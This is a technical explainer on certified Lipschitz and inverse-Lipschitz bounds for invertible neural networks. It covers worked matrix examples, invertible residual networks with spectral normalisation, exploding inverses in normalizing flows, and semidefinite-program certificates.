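# Certified Lipschitz and inverse-Lipschitz bounds for invertible neural networks, and what they guarantee about robustness

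## What do Lipschitz and inverse-Lipschitz bounds say about a network?

A neural network is a function that turns an input vector, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output vector, such as a list of class scores. A Lipschitz bound for the network is a number ν such that the distance between any two outputs is at most ν times the distance between their inputs. If ν is small, a slight change to the input cannot change the output much. An inverse-Lipschitz bound is a positive number μ such that the distance between any two outputs is at least μ times the distance between their inputs. If μ is well above zero, clearly different inputs cannot produce almost the same output. A network that satisfies both bounds is called bi-Lipschitz.

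Machine-learning researchers took up ν mainly because of adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice but still change the network's output, such as the predicted class of an image. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* that Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker can compute such perturbations against support vector machines and neural networks, and that Szegedy and colleagues independently found them in deep image classifiers. Szegedy's group already had a partial explanation in terms of ν. They bounded how much each layer could amplify a perturbation and found that the bounds were large. If ν is known to be small, one can use it and the gap between an input's two highest class scores to compute a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation of that input changes the predicted class.

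The bound μ comes from work on invertible networks. An invertible network has as many outputs as inputs, and its inverse is a function that maps each output back to the one input that produced it. The best-known use is the normalizing flow, a generative model that learns an invertible map between a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and a complicated one, such as the distribution of photographs of faces. The model can then draw samples and compute exact likelihoods. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, list further uses, including inverse problems (recovering causes from measurements) and training with less memory, since a program can recompute a layer's inputs from its outputs instead of storing them. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through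 a direct parameterization*, write that bi-Lipschitz networks help prevent feature collapse in uncertainty estimation, where unfamiliar inputs land on the same internal features as familiar ones. Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2026), in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, have since extended the idea to recurrent networks that process signals of arbitrary length, with applications in control.

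### Definitions and a worked example

Let F be a map from n-dimensional space to itself, and write ‖·‖ for Euclidean length. In the notation of Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, F is (μ, ν)-Lipschitz, with 0 < μ ≤ ν, if every pair of inputs x and x′ satisfies

μ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ ν‖x − x′‖.

The ratio τ = ν/μ is called the distortion and is always at least 1. Multiplying every output by 10 multiplies both μ and ν by 10 and leaves τ unchanged, so τ measures how unevenly the map may stretch distances, regardless of scale. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*, a 2019 paper, instead combines both bounds into a single number M, the smallest for which the inequality holds with μ = 1/M and ν = M. Unlike τ, M depends on scale, so a map that doubles every distance has M = 2 although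 its distortion is 1.

A Lipschitz bound guards against oversensitivity, where a tiny perturbation changes the output a great deal, and an inverse-Lipschitz bound guards against excessive invariance, where a large and meaningful change of input leaves the network's decision unchanged. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (Cui, Bertalan and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these two defects and connects excessive invariance with a failure of invertibility.

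For an invertible linear map, the best constants μ and ν are the smallest and largest singular values of its matrix. For example, the matrix A with rows (2.25, 1.75) and (1.75, 2.25) sends (1, 1) to (4, 4) and (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5). A stretches these two perpendicular directions the most and the least, so its singular values are 4 and 0.5. It stretches every other direction by a factor in between. The vector (1, 0), for instance, goes to (2.25, 1.75), whose length is about 2.85. So μ = 0.5, ν = 4 and τ = 8, and a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the output by at least 0.05 and at most 0.4.

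The inverse of A has rows (1.125, −0.875) and (−0.875, 1.125). It takes (1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25) and (1, −1) to (2, −2), so its singular values are 0.25 and 2, which are 1/ν and 1/μ. Its distortion is again 8. For a matrix, distortion is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, also called the condition number. An orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects, has all its singular values equal to 1, so its distortion is 1, the smallest possible.

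A nonlinear network behaves like a different matrix near each input, namely its Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Letting x′ approach x along a straight line in the inequality above shows that, wherever F is differentiable, all singular values of the Jacobian lie between μ and ν. For ν, the converse also holds. Behrmann and colleagues note, citing a theorem of Federer, that the smallest valid ν for a differentiable Lipschitz map equals the supremum of the Jacobian's largest singular value over all inputs.

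Checking singular values, even at every input where they exist, does not prove an inverse-Lipschitz bound μ for a ReLU network. The function |x| is a small ReLU network, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so its only singular value is 1 wherever it exists. Yet the inputs 1 and −1 have the same output, so no positive μ can hold. A theorem of Hadamard rules this out for continuously differentiable maps of the whole space to itself whose smallest singular value stays above a fixed positive number, but ReLU networks have kinks, so the theorem does not apply to them. Cui and colleagues therefore look for points near which the determinant of the Jacobian vanishes or changes sign, as the slope of |x| changes sign at zero.

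### Strong monotonicity and the inverse

The inverse-Lipschitz inequality puts a floor under the length of the output difference and leaves its direction free. A stronger condition, which is often easier to prove for a single layer, also restricts the direction. F is μ-strongly monotone, for a positive μ, if

⟨F(x) − F(x′), x − x′⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x′‖²

for all x and x′, where ⟨·, ·⟩ is the inner product. In geometric terms, the output difference must have a component along the input difference, pointing the same way and at least μ times as long.

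Strong monotonicity implies the inverse-Lipschitz bound with the same μ. If two inputs differ by Δx and their outputs differ by Δy, strong monotonicity means that μ‖Δx‖² ≤ ⟨Δy, Δx⟩, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ⟨Δy, Δx⟩ ≤ ‖Δy‖‖Δx‖. Combining the two and dividing by ‖Δx‖ gives the inverse-Lipschitz bound, μ‖Δx‖ ≤ ‖Δy‖. However, a map can satisfy the inverse-Lipschitz bound without being monotone. For example, the map that sends x to −x preserves every distance, so μ = ν = 1, but it is not monotone because ⟨Δy, Δx⟩ = −‖Δx‖².

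If F also has the Lipschitz bound ν, then the cosine of the angle between Δx and Δy is at least μ/ν, or 1/τ. Wang and colleagues use this angle to illustrate the difference between the two conditions in the plane. For a given Δx, a bi-Lipschitz map may place Δy anywhere in a ring, while a strongly monotone and Lipschitz map must place it in a half-moon on the same side as Δx. A distortion of 8 allows a turn of up to about 83 degrees. The matrix A above is strongly monotone with μ = 0.5 and turns no vector by more than about 51 degrees, so the general limit can be loose even for a linear map.

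If F is (μ, ν)-Lipschitz, two different inputs x and x′ have outputs at least μ‖x − x′‖ apart, so no two inputs share an output. To be invertible on the whole space, F must also reach every point in it. Proving that it does takes a topological argument, which requires a finite number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample for infinite signals. An operator that delays a signal by one step and puts a zero in front preserves all distances, so μ = ν = 1, but it can only produce signals that start with zero.

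Once the inverse exists, its bounds follow by substitution. Let y = F(x) and y′ = F(x′). Then the original inequality reads

μ‖F⁻¹(y) − F⁻¹(y′)‖ ≤ ‖y − y′‖ ≤ ν‖F⁻¹(y) − F⁻¹(y′)‖,

and dividing the left part by μ and the right part by ν gives

(1/ν)‖y − y′‖ ≤ ‖F⁻¹(y) − F⁻¹(y′)‖ ≤ (1/μ)‖y − y′‖.

So F⁻¹ is (1/ν, 1/μ)-Lipschitz. Okuno and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimax Analysis for Inverse Risk in Nonparametric Planer Invertible Regression*, use the same substitution for maps from a square to itself, and it works in any dimension.

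The factor 1/μ matters in practice because computers round. If rounding shifts the output by a small vector δ, an otherwise exact inverse returns an input that may be wrong by as much as ‖δ‖/μ. Behrmann and colleagues tested this on Glow, a normalizing flow whose layers need not have any global μ. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and it reconstructed CIFAR-10 images accurately. On images of random noise, every reconstruction overflowed to infinity, as did 37% of those for a dataset of textures. A Residual Flow, whose layers do have a global μ, never overflowed on any of the datasets, although its reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 was larger than Glow's. A network that is invertible in exact arithmetic can therefore fail to be invertible in floating-point arithmetic, and a certified μ that is not too small limits the reconstruction error.

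### Composition

A network is a stack of layers, and multiplying the layers' bounds gives bounds for the whole network. If F₁ is (μ₁, ν₁)-Lipschitz and F₂ is (μ₂, ν₂)-Lipschitz, then F₂ ∘ F₁ is (μ₁μ₂, ν₁ν₂)-Lipschitz. This follows from applying F₂'s bounds to F₁'s outputs at any two inputs, and then F₁'s bounds to the inputs themselves. Distortions multiply as well. Together, ten layers with bounds (0.9, 1.1) have a μ of about 0.35, a ν of about 2.6 and a distortion of about 7.4. Ten layers with bounds (0.5, 1.5) have a distortion of 59,049.

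Multiplying the layers' constants always gives valid bounds, but they can be very loose. For example, applying the matrix A and then its inverse gives the identity map, whose true constants are both 1, but the product rule gives ν = 4 × 2 = 8 and μ = 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The rule assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, but here the inverse stretches least the direction that A stretches most.

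A composition of strongly monotone layers need not be strongly monotone. For example, a rotation of the plane by 60 degrees is strongly monotone with μ = 0.5, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Two such rotations make a rotation by 120 degrees, whose cosine is −0.5, so the composition is not monotone. Each strongly monotone layer keeps the output difference within 90 degrees of the input difference, but the angles can add up across layers. Inverse-Lipschitz bounds don't depend on direction, so they still hold under composition when multiplied together. For the double rotation, this gives a lower bound of 0.25, while the true constant is 1. Wang and colleagues therefore prove strong monotonicity for the individual layers of their network, the BiLipNet, and keep only the bi-Lipschitz bounds for the full stack.

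### True constants, certified bounds and estimates

People use "Lipschitz constant" for three numbers, and the differences matter for safety. The true Lipschitz constant is the smallest ν that holds for all pairs of inputs, and the true inverse-Lipschitz constant is the largest such μ. A certified bound is a value proved to hold for all pairs, even if it isn't the tightest possible. An estimate comes from computing the ratio of output distance to input distance, or the singular values of the Jacobian, at a finite number of inputs and taking the largest value for ν or the smallest for μ.

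| | Lipschitz side | Inverse-Lipschitz side |
|---|---|---|
| Certified bound | At or above the true constant | At or below the true constant |
| Extreme over samples | At or below the true constant | At or above the true constant |

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is impractical for most networks. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that it is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, cite a later result by Jordan and Dimakis that rules out even good approximations in general, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. In practice, one can either prove an upper bound, which may be too high, or estimate the constant from measurements, which may underestimate it.

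Estimating either constant from a finite sample errs on the unsafe side. The sample can miss the pair of inputs that the network pulls furthest apart, which makes the estimate of ν too low and the network look more robust than it is. It can also miss the pair that the network pushes closest together, which makes the estimate of μ too high. Random sampling is poorly suited to finding such pairs because, as Brau and colleagues observe, adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) treats the resulting false negatives, networks that pass as robust but are not, as more serious than the false alarms that come from a loose upper bound. Too many false alarms still make a bound useless, so tightness also matters.

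CLEVER was the best-known statistical attempt to get around the difficulty. Weng and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). They sampled gradients around an input, fitted an extreme-value distribution to the largest ones, and used the distribution's endpoint as the local Lipschitz constant. They described the resulting robustness score as an estimate of a lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs. Because the endpoint is extrapolated, the score can be above or below the true bound. Goodfellow (2018) replied in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and constructed an example in which CLEVER fails. A staircase function in front of a sensitive network rounds the input to one of 255 levels, with very steep ramps in place of the jumps to keep the function Lipschitz.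 Almost every sampled gradient is then zero, so CLEVER scores the network as highly robust.

Even in one dimension, random sampling can easily miss the steepest parts of a function. If the ramps take up one ten-thousandth of each step, the staircase has a Lipschitz constant of 10,000, but a thousand randomly sampled gradients will all be zero about nine times in ten. Sampling can also overestimate μ. If a function on the unit interval has slope 1 everywhere except on a flat stretch of length one ten-thousandth, no positive μ holds for it, but the smallest slope among a thousand random samples will still be 1 about nine times in ten.

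Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, say that estimates of the Lipschitz constant give a general sense of how robust a network is but do not certify anything. When comparing models, estimates can even track behaviour better than a loose proven bound does. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) computed both a product upper bound and a sampled lower bound, and for two of its network families, smaller sampled values went with higher accuracy under attack.

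A penalty added to the training objective can discourage extreme stretching at the sampled inputs. Behrmann and colleagues found such penalties useful where a network needs to be invertible only near its training data. But the penalty acts only on samples, and Kinoshita and Toyoizumi point out that a network trained this way may not be bi-Lipschitz. A guarantee for every input has to come from how the layers are built. In an invertible residual network, for example, each layer adds to its input a correction with a Lipschitz constant below 1.

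## How do invertible residual networks get their bounds from spectral normalisation?

An ordinary residual network, or ResNet, is a stack of blocks that each compute F(x) = x + g(x), where g is a small network with a few layers. Such a block is not always invertible. If g(x) = −x, for example, it sends every input to zero.

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2019) proved in *Invertible Residual Networks* that the block is invertible if g has a Lipschitz bound c below 1. The block then has a Lipschitz bound of 1 + c and an inverse-Lipschitz bound of 1 − c. They named the resulting network the i-ResNet. To keep c below 1 during training, they used spectral normalisation, which shrinks any weight matrix whose spectral norm is too large.

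### The bounds of one layer

Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and let Δg be the difference between the two values of g, so that ‖Δg‖ ≤ c‖Δx‖. The two outputs of the layer then differ by Δx + Δg. The triangle inequality gives the upper bound:

‖Δx + Δg‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖ + ‖Δg‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖Δx‖.

For the lower bound, write Δx as (Δx + Δg) − Δg. The triangle inequality then gives ‖Δx‖ ≤ ‖Δx + Δg‖ + ‖Δg‖, and rearranging gives

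‖Δx + Δg‖ ≥ ‖Δx‖ − ‖Δg‖ ≥ (1 − c)‖Δx‖.

So the layer is (1 − c, 1 + c)-Lipschitz, and its distortion is (1 + c)/(1 − c), which is 3 at c = 0.5 and 19 at c = 0.9. No bounds that depend only on c can be tighter, because in the plane the map g(x₁, x₂) = (cx₁, −cx₂) has Lipschitz constant c, and adding it to the input multiplies the first coordinate by 1 + c and the second by 1 − c.

The layer is also strongly monotone with μ = 1 − c, because ⟨Δx + Δg, Δx⟩ = ‖Δx‖² + ⟨Δg, Δx⟩, and the last term is at least −c‖Δx‖² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. However, some maps that are both strongly monotone and Lipschitz are not i-ResNet layers. For example, writing F(x) = 5x as x + g(x) gives g(x) = 4x, whose Lipschitz constant is 4, while an i-ResNet requires a constant below 1.

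### Running a layer backwards

Inverting the layer means finding the x that solves y = x + g(x) for a given y. There is no formula for it, but the equation rearranges to x = y − g(x), which suggests an iteration. Start with x⁰ = y and repeatedly compute

xᵏ⁺¹ = y − g(xᵏ).

Subtracting x = y − g(x) from this gives ‖xᵏ⁺¹ − x‖ = ‖g(xᵏ) − g(x)‖ ≤ c‖xᵏ − x‖, so each step multiplies the error by at most c. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, every y has exactly one solution x. The layer therefore maps onto the whole space, and proving this requires no separate topological argument.

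For a one-dimensional example, let g(x) = 0.5 sin x, so that c = 0.5, and let y = 1. The iteration produces 1, 0.579, 0.726, 0.668, 0.690 and so on, approaching the solution 0.684 from alternate sides. Each step multiplies the error by roughly 0.4, slightly better than the guaranteed factor of 0.5, because the slope of g near the solution is only about 0.39.

The iteration needs at most 7 steps to cut the error a hundredfold at c = 0.5, 44 at c = 0.9 and 459 at c = 0.99. These figures are relative to the starting point's error, which the user does not know. Behrmann and colleagues therefore also bound ‖xᵏ − x‖ by cᵏ/(1 − c) times ‖x¹ − x⁰‖, which the user can compute after one step. At c = 0.9 the factor 1/(1 − c) is 10, and 66 steps guarantee an error below a hundredth of the length of the first step.

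### How spectral normalisation enforces c

Everything so far assumes a proven c below 1. In an i-ResNet for images, g alternates three convolutions with activation functions:

g(x) = W₃φ(W₂φ(W₁x)).

Bias terms cancel in the difference between two outputs. Common activations such as ReLU and tanh have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and some have a smaller one. Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, correcting earlier work that gave 1. The Lipschitz constant of a linear map is its spectral norm, so the composition rule gives Lip(g) ≤ ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖‖W₃‖. This product can be far above the true constant of g, but the layer's bounds hold as long as the product is below 1.

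Spectral normalisation limits each factor of the product separately, using a coefficient s below 1 that the user picks. If a matrix's estimated spectral norm exceeds s, the training program scales the matrix by s divided by the estimate. Otherwise it leaves the matrix alone. Here c is the bound on the whole of g, whereas the 2019 paper uses the letter for the coefficient that caps each matrix. With three convolutions per block, s = 0.9 gives c = 0.9³ = 0.729, so the block's bounds are 0.271 and 1.729. The iteration then needs at most 15 steps to reduce the error a hundredfold. This fits the CIFAR-10 results of Behrmann and colleagues, who found that 5 to 20 steps per block gave reconstructions that looked perfect.

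Computing spectral norms exactly at every training step would take a lot of computation, so programs estimate them by power iteration. The method starts with a random unit vector v. Each round multiplies v by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescales the result to length 1. This multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value before rescaling, so the direction that W stretches most soon dominates. The estimate is the length of Wv. For the matrix A of the earlier worked example, with singular values 4 and 0.5, the starting vector (1, 0) gives a first estimate of 2.85, and one round raises it to 3.9995.

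For an m × n matrix, T rounds take on the order of Tmn operations. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, still use this method to regularise small residual networks, about ten units wide and five layers deep, and find the overhead mostly negligible compared with the rest of their model. The overhead was more noticeable in the i-ResNet, where one round per training step raised the time for a forward and backward pass over 128 images from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

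The constraint reduced the i-ResNet's accuracy only slightly when s was close to 1. On CIFAR-10, a network with the same architecture and no constraint misclassified 6.69% of test images, against 6.78% at s = 0.9 and 8.71% at s = 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding error rates were 23.97%, 24.58% and 29.45%. Fixed-point iteration failed completely to recover CIFAR-10 images from the unconstrained network, but it recovered MNIST images of handwritten digits almost exactly. A network can therefore turn out to be invertible without the constraint, but this is not guaranteed.

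Keeping c below 1 also lets the i-ResNet serve as a normalizing flow. Computing a likelihood requires the logarithm of the determinant of I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of g. This logarithm equals the infinite series tr(J) − tr(J²)/2 + tr(J³)/3 − …, where tr is the trace, and the series converges because the spectral norm of J is below 1. The i-ResNet keeps only the first few terms, which biases the result. The Residual Flow, a successor by Chen and colleagues, removes the bias by computing a random number of terms and reweighting them.

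### Deeper blocks: i-DenseNets

*Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish* (Perugachi-Diaz, Tomczak and Bhulai, 2021) replaces g with a densely connected network, in which each layer h outputs its input x with new features φ(Wx) appended. A final 1 × 1 convolution reduces the result to the size of the original input.

If a layer concatenates two parts with Lipschitz bounds K₁ and K₂, the squared length of the output difference is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. This is at most (K₁² + K₂²)‖Δx‖², so the layer has a bound of √(K₁² + K₂²). In a dense layer, one part is a copy of the input, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and spectral normalisation keeps the other part below 1, so the layer has a bound of √2. Dividing its output by √2 brings the bound down to 1. Without that division, three dense layers in a row could have a bound of about 2.8, and g would no longer be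 certified as a contraction.

This division gives the copied input and the new features equal weight. Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues instead let the network learn two weights, η₁ and η₂, and divide by √(η₁² + η₂²), which keeps the bound at 1 whatever the weights are.

They also designed an activation function, CLipSwish, to reduce the loss of gradient. When every layer has a bound of at most 1, the gradient tends to shrink from layer to layer, especially where the activation is nearly flat. Residual Flows use LipSwish, a smooth relative of ReLU that is nearly flat for large negative inputs. CLipSwish outputs both LipSwish(x) and LipSwish(−x), so at least one of them has a useful slope. Where one output is steepest, with a slope of about 1, the other has a slope of only about 0.09 in absolute value. The true bound is therefore about 1.004, well below the √2 (about 1.414) given by the concatenation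 rule. Dividing by 1.004 instead of 1.414 shrinks the signal much less.

With roughly equal numbers of parameters, the i-DenseNet reached 3.25 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, where lower is better, against 3.28 for the Residual Flow and 3.45 for the original i-ResNet. On ImageNet32, a set of downsized photographs, it reached 3.98 against the Residual Flow's 4.01. Each result comes from a single training run, which Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues justify by saying that scores fluctuate little between runs.

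### The bounds of a stack

For L layers with the same c, the composition rule gives μ = (1 − c)ᴸ and ν = (1 + c)ᴸ. Wang and colleagues compared spectral normalisation with their own method using four-layer stacks and three values of c. These stacks have the following bounds.

| c | μ for four layers | ν for four layers | Distortion τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.179 | 3.32 | 18.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.0150 | 7.41 | 494 |
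| 0.95 | 0.00000625 | 14.5 | 2.3 million |

Nearly all of the growth in distortion comes from the fall in μ. Between c = 0.35 and c = 0.95, ν rises by a factor of 4.4, while μ falls by a factor of 28,561, because 1 − c approaches zero as c approaches 1, whereas 1 + c only approaches 2. A c near 1 therefore makes the inverse-Lipschitz bound very weak, but someone who needs only an upper bound can use a c near 1 or even above it. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, quote only the upper bound (1 + c)ᴸ for their networks.

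In deep networks the certified μ becomes too small to be practically useful. A stack of 39 blocks with s = 0.9 and three convolutions per block has a certified μ of about 10⁻²². Under that bound, inversion could magnify a rounding error by a factor of 10²², although i-ResNets of this kind reconstruct images well. The bounds still distinguish designs that have a global μ from those that have none. Behrmann and colleagues recommend using them this way and note that people rarely rely on the numbers themselves.

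### What can void the certificate

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, because W cannot stretch a unit vector to a length greater than that norm. An underestimate is unsafe because rescaling by it leaves the matrix with a larger norm than intended. In the example above, suppose a program stopped at the first estimate, 2.85, and used it to rescale the matrix to a norm of 0.9. The true norm would be 0.9 × 4/2.85, or about 1.26, and the layer would not be a contraction. With one more round before rescaling, the true norm would be 0.9001.

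Behrmann and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their estimate does not guarantee a norm of at most s. They therefore checked the trained networks with a method by Sedghi and colleagues that uses a Fourier transform to compute a convolution's singular values exactly. In all four i-ResNets they examined, with s between 0.3 and 0.9, every layer's largest singular value was below 1 and roughly equal to s. In the unconstrained networks, the largest singular value was above 1 in about two thirds of the layers. The check confirms that the i-ResNets are invertible, but a certified μ should be based on the measured norms rather than the intended ones. If the true constant of g is 0.96 and the certificate is calculated with 0.95, the μ of one layer is 0.04 instead of 0.05, and the μ of four such layers is 41% of the stated value.

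The standard version of spectral normalisation, introduced by Miyato and colleagues in 2018, can give the wrong bound for a convolution. It reshapes the convolution's kernel into a matrix and normalises that matrix. But the convolution applies the kernel at every position of the image, so it is a much larger linear map, and its spectral norm can differ from the matrix's unless the kernel is 1 × 1. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel whose nine entries are all 1/3 has a norm of exactly 1 when reshaped into a single row. Applied to an image of uniform brightness, it triples the brightness of each pixel away from the border, because the new value is a third of the sum of nine equal values. Normalising the reshaped kernel would therefore certify a Lipschitz constant of 1 for a layer whose true constant is close to 3. To avoid this, Behrmann and colleagues followed Gouk and colleagues in running power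 iteration on the convolution itself and its transpose.

Batch normalisation can undo the constraint even when the weights satisfy it. It subtracts each channel's mean over a batch of images, divides by the channel's standard deviation and applies a learned scale. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a learned scale of 1, batch normalisation multiplies differences in that channel by 10, even if the preceding convolution had a norm of 0.9. For this reason, Wang and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the spectrally normalised networks in their comparison.

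I-ResNets use ActNorm instead, which multiplies each channel by a learned scale that does not depend on the batch. ActNorm sits between the blocks, so it does not change any block's c. But its smallest and largest absolute scales bound how much it can shrink or stretch distances, and a certificate for the whole network must include these bounds as factors.

### Exploding inverses

Most normalizing flows use invertible coupling layers instead of residual layers. A coupling layer splits the input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, leaves x₁ unchanged, and changes x₂ in a way that depends on x₁. An additive coupling layer computes x₂ + t(x₁), where t can be any network, and its inverse subtracts t(x₁). An affine coupling layer, the kind used in Glow, also multiplies x₂ by a nonzero scale that depends on x₁.

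In their 2021 study of exploding inverses, Behrmann and colleagues worked out or collected bounds for each design. These are their results, with the bound on the inverse turned into a value of μ:

| Layer | ν | μ |
|---|---|---|
| Additive coupling | 1 + Lip(t) | 1/(1 + Lip(t)) |
| Affine coupling | No global bound | No global bound |
| Residual, Lip(g) ≤ c < 1 | 1 + c | 1 − c |

An affine layer can lack global bounds. One example sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂σ(x₁)), where σ is the sigmoid, which takes values between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 0 the slope of σ is 1/4, so the second output changes with x₁ at a rate of x₂/4. Since x₂ can be arbitrarily large, no finite upper bound ν holds everywhere. At x₁ = −10, σ(x₁) is about 0.00005, so two very different values of x₂ can give almost the same output. As x₁ decreases further, σ(x₁) approaches zero, so no positive lower bound μ holds everywhere either.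 Both constants exist on a bounded region, but they depend on the region.

An inverse explodes when the singular values of its Jacobian can become arbitrarily large. In the study's simplest demonstration, every affine layer multiplies x₂ by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Inverting each layer multiplies any rounding error by 10, so ten layers magnify the error ten billion times.

Trained networks failed in the same way. In Glow, noise and texture images overflowed, as did a quarter of the images in Places, a set of photographs of scenes, and 39% of those in Tiny ImageNet. House numbers from street photographs caused no overflow. In a two-dimensional test with a checkerboard pattern, affine models poorly reconstructed points outside the square that contained the training data. An affine model of celebrity faces even produced invalid pixels in its own samples.

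Failures also occurred very close to the training images. Flows train on images with a little random noise added to make the pixel values continuous. Behrmann and colleagues searched within the range of that noise for the version of a face image that each model would reconstruct worst. The affine models' reconstructions broke down completely, even though the altered image looked the same as the original, but the Residual Flow's did not. Its visible errors came from running only five fixed-point steps, and they disappeared with more steps. Behrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the test was easier on the Residual Flow, because the search used this five-step inverse but had the exact inverse of the affine models. They argue from the proven bounds that a better attack would not break the Residual Flow. But this model had 48 blocks and s = 0.98, so its certified μ is far too small to support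 that argument on its own.

The remedy depends on whether the network must be invertible everywhere or only near its data. Restricting the affine scale to values between 0.5 and 1 removed the visible errors in samples from a CIFAR-10 flow. The training score was also slightly better, at 3.25 bits per dimension against 3.27 with the usual range. But the restricted model still became unstable outside the checkerboard's training region and failed under the search on face images, because the restriction does not create global bounds. Additive layers have global bounds, and spectral normalisation of t can keep them moderate. If t is unconstrained, Lip(t) may be huge, and additive models had exploding inverses when Behrmann and colleagues trained them with a purely adversarial loss. For flows that have to handle unfamiliar inputs, they recommend designs such as the Residual Flow.

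Behrmann and colleagues tested two penalties intended to keep CIFAR-10 classifiers invertible near the training data, so that they could be trained with less memory. Without a penalty, an affine classifier reached 89.07% accuracy, but the smallest singular value of its Jacobian was about 2 × 10⁻¹² and its reconstructions overflowed, which made memory-saving training impossible.

One penalty takes a small random step from each training input, measures how far the output moves, and does the same for the inverse. It reduced the condition number from about 10¹⁵ to 160, with an accuracy of 89.47%. Applying it at every tenth training step increased training time by 26%. The other penalty adds a small multiple of the normalizing-flow loss. That loss contains the logarithm of each singular value, and the logarithm falls steeply near zero, so training avoids very small singular values. This penalty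 gave a condition number of 2,200 and an accuracy of 89.71%, but increasing its weight a hundredfold lowered accuracy to 83.28%. Behrmann and colleagues ran these tests only on coupling layers, because the iterative inverse of an i-ResNet takes too much computation for memory-saving training.

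## How does an incremental quadratic constraint certify both bounds?

Spectral normalisation bounds each weight matrix separately and multiplies the results. Incremental quadratic constraints can instead bound a whole network or residual layer in one proof. They are quadratic inequalities that hold for the differences between any two runs of the network or layer. Every common activation function satisfies a simple one. Adding these inequalities with suitable coefficients can prove an upper bound ν and, for some architectures, a lower bound μ.

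### The activation inequality

The analysis compares two runs of the same network on different inputs by subtracting each quantity in one run from the same quantity in the other. Let Δx be the difference in the inputs, Δv in the values entering the activation functions, Δz in the values leaving them, and Δy in the outputs. Biases cancel, so a layer v = Ux + b gives Δv = UΔx exactly. Only the step from Δv to Δz is nonlinear.

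Suppose the slope of the activation function between any two points lies in [0, 1], as it does for ReLU and tanh. Then neuron i satisfies Δzᵢ = sᵢΔvᵢ for some number sᵢ between 0 and 1. This number depends on the two inputs, so a proof for all inputs cannot assume its value. But whatever it is,

(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ)Δzᵢ = (1 − sᵢ)sᵢ(Δvᵢ)² ≥ 0.

For example, if the input of a ReLU rises from −1 to 3, then Δv = 4 and Δz = 3, so the product Δz(Δv − Δz) is 3. The inequality is stronger than a Lipschitz bound of 1, which would also allow Δz = −4, because it rules out an activation moving in the opposite direction to its input.

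The inequality still holds after multiplication by a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, and so does the sum over all neurons:

⟨Δv − Δz, ΛΔz⟩ = Σ λᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ)Δzᵢ ≥ 0,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the weights, called the multiplier.

### From activation inequalities to a bound

Take the network f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which roughly follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. The inputs of both neurons change by Δx, and Δy = Δz₁ − Δz₂. Expanding the right-hand side confirms that

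Δx² − Δy² = (Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)² + 2(Δx − Δz₁)Δz₁ + 2(Δx − Δz₂)Δz₂.

The first term on the right-hand side is a square, and the other two are nonnegative by the activation inequalities, so |Δy| ≤ |Δx| for every pair of inputs, which certifies ν = 1. The steepest slope of f is about 0.93, so this bound is nearly tight, whereas multiplying spectral norms gives 2. The gap arises because the proof uses only the fact that each neuron's slope lies in [0, 1]. If one neuron could have slope 1 while the other had slope 0, the constant would be exactly 1.

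For a larger network, a computer has to find the weights. It starts from the target inequality, here ν²Δx² − Δy² ≥ 0, and subtracts twice the weighted sum of activation terms. If the remainder is never negative, the target must hold, because it equals the remainder plus something that is never negative. In the example, the remainder is a quadratic expression in (Δx, Δz₁, Δz₂) with the matrix

- row 1: ν², −λ₁, −λ₂
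- row 2: −λ₁, 2λ₁ − 1, 1
- row 3: −λ₂, 1, 2λ₂ − 1.

A quadratic expression is never negative exactly when its symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Its entries depend linearly on the unknowns ν², λ₁ and λ₂, so this constraint is a linear matrix inequality. Minimising ν² under this constraint is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem that standard software can solve to its global optimum. Here the optimum is ν² = λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, which gives the proof above.

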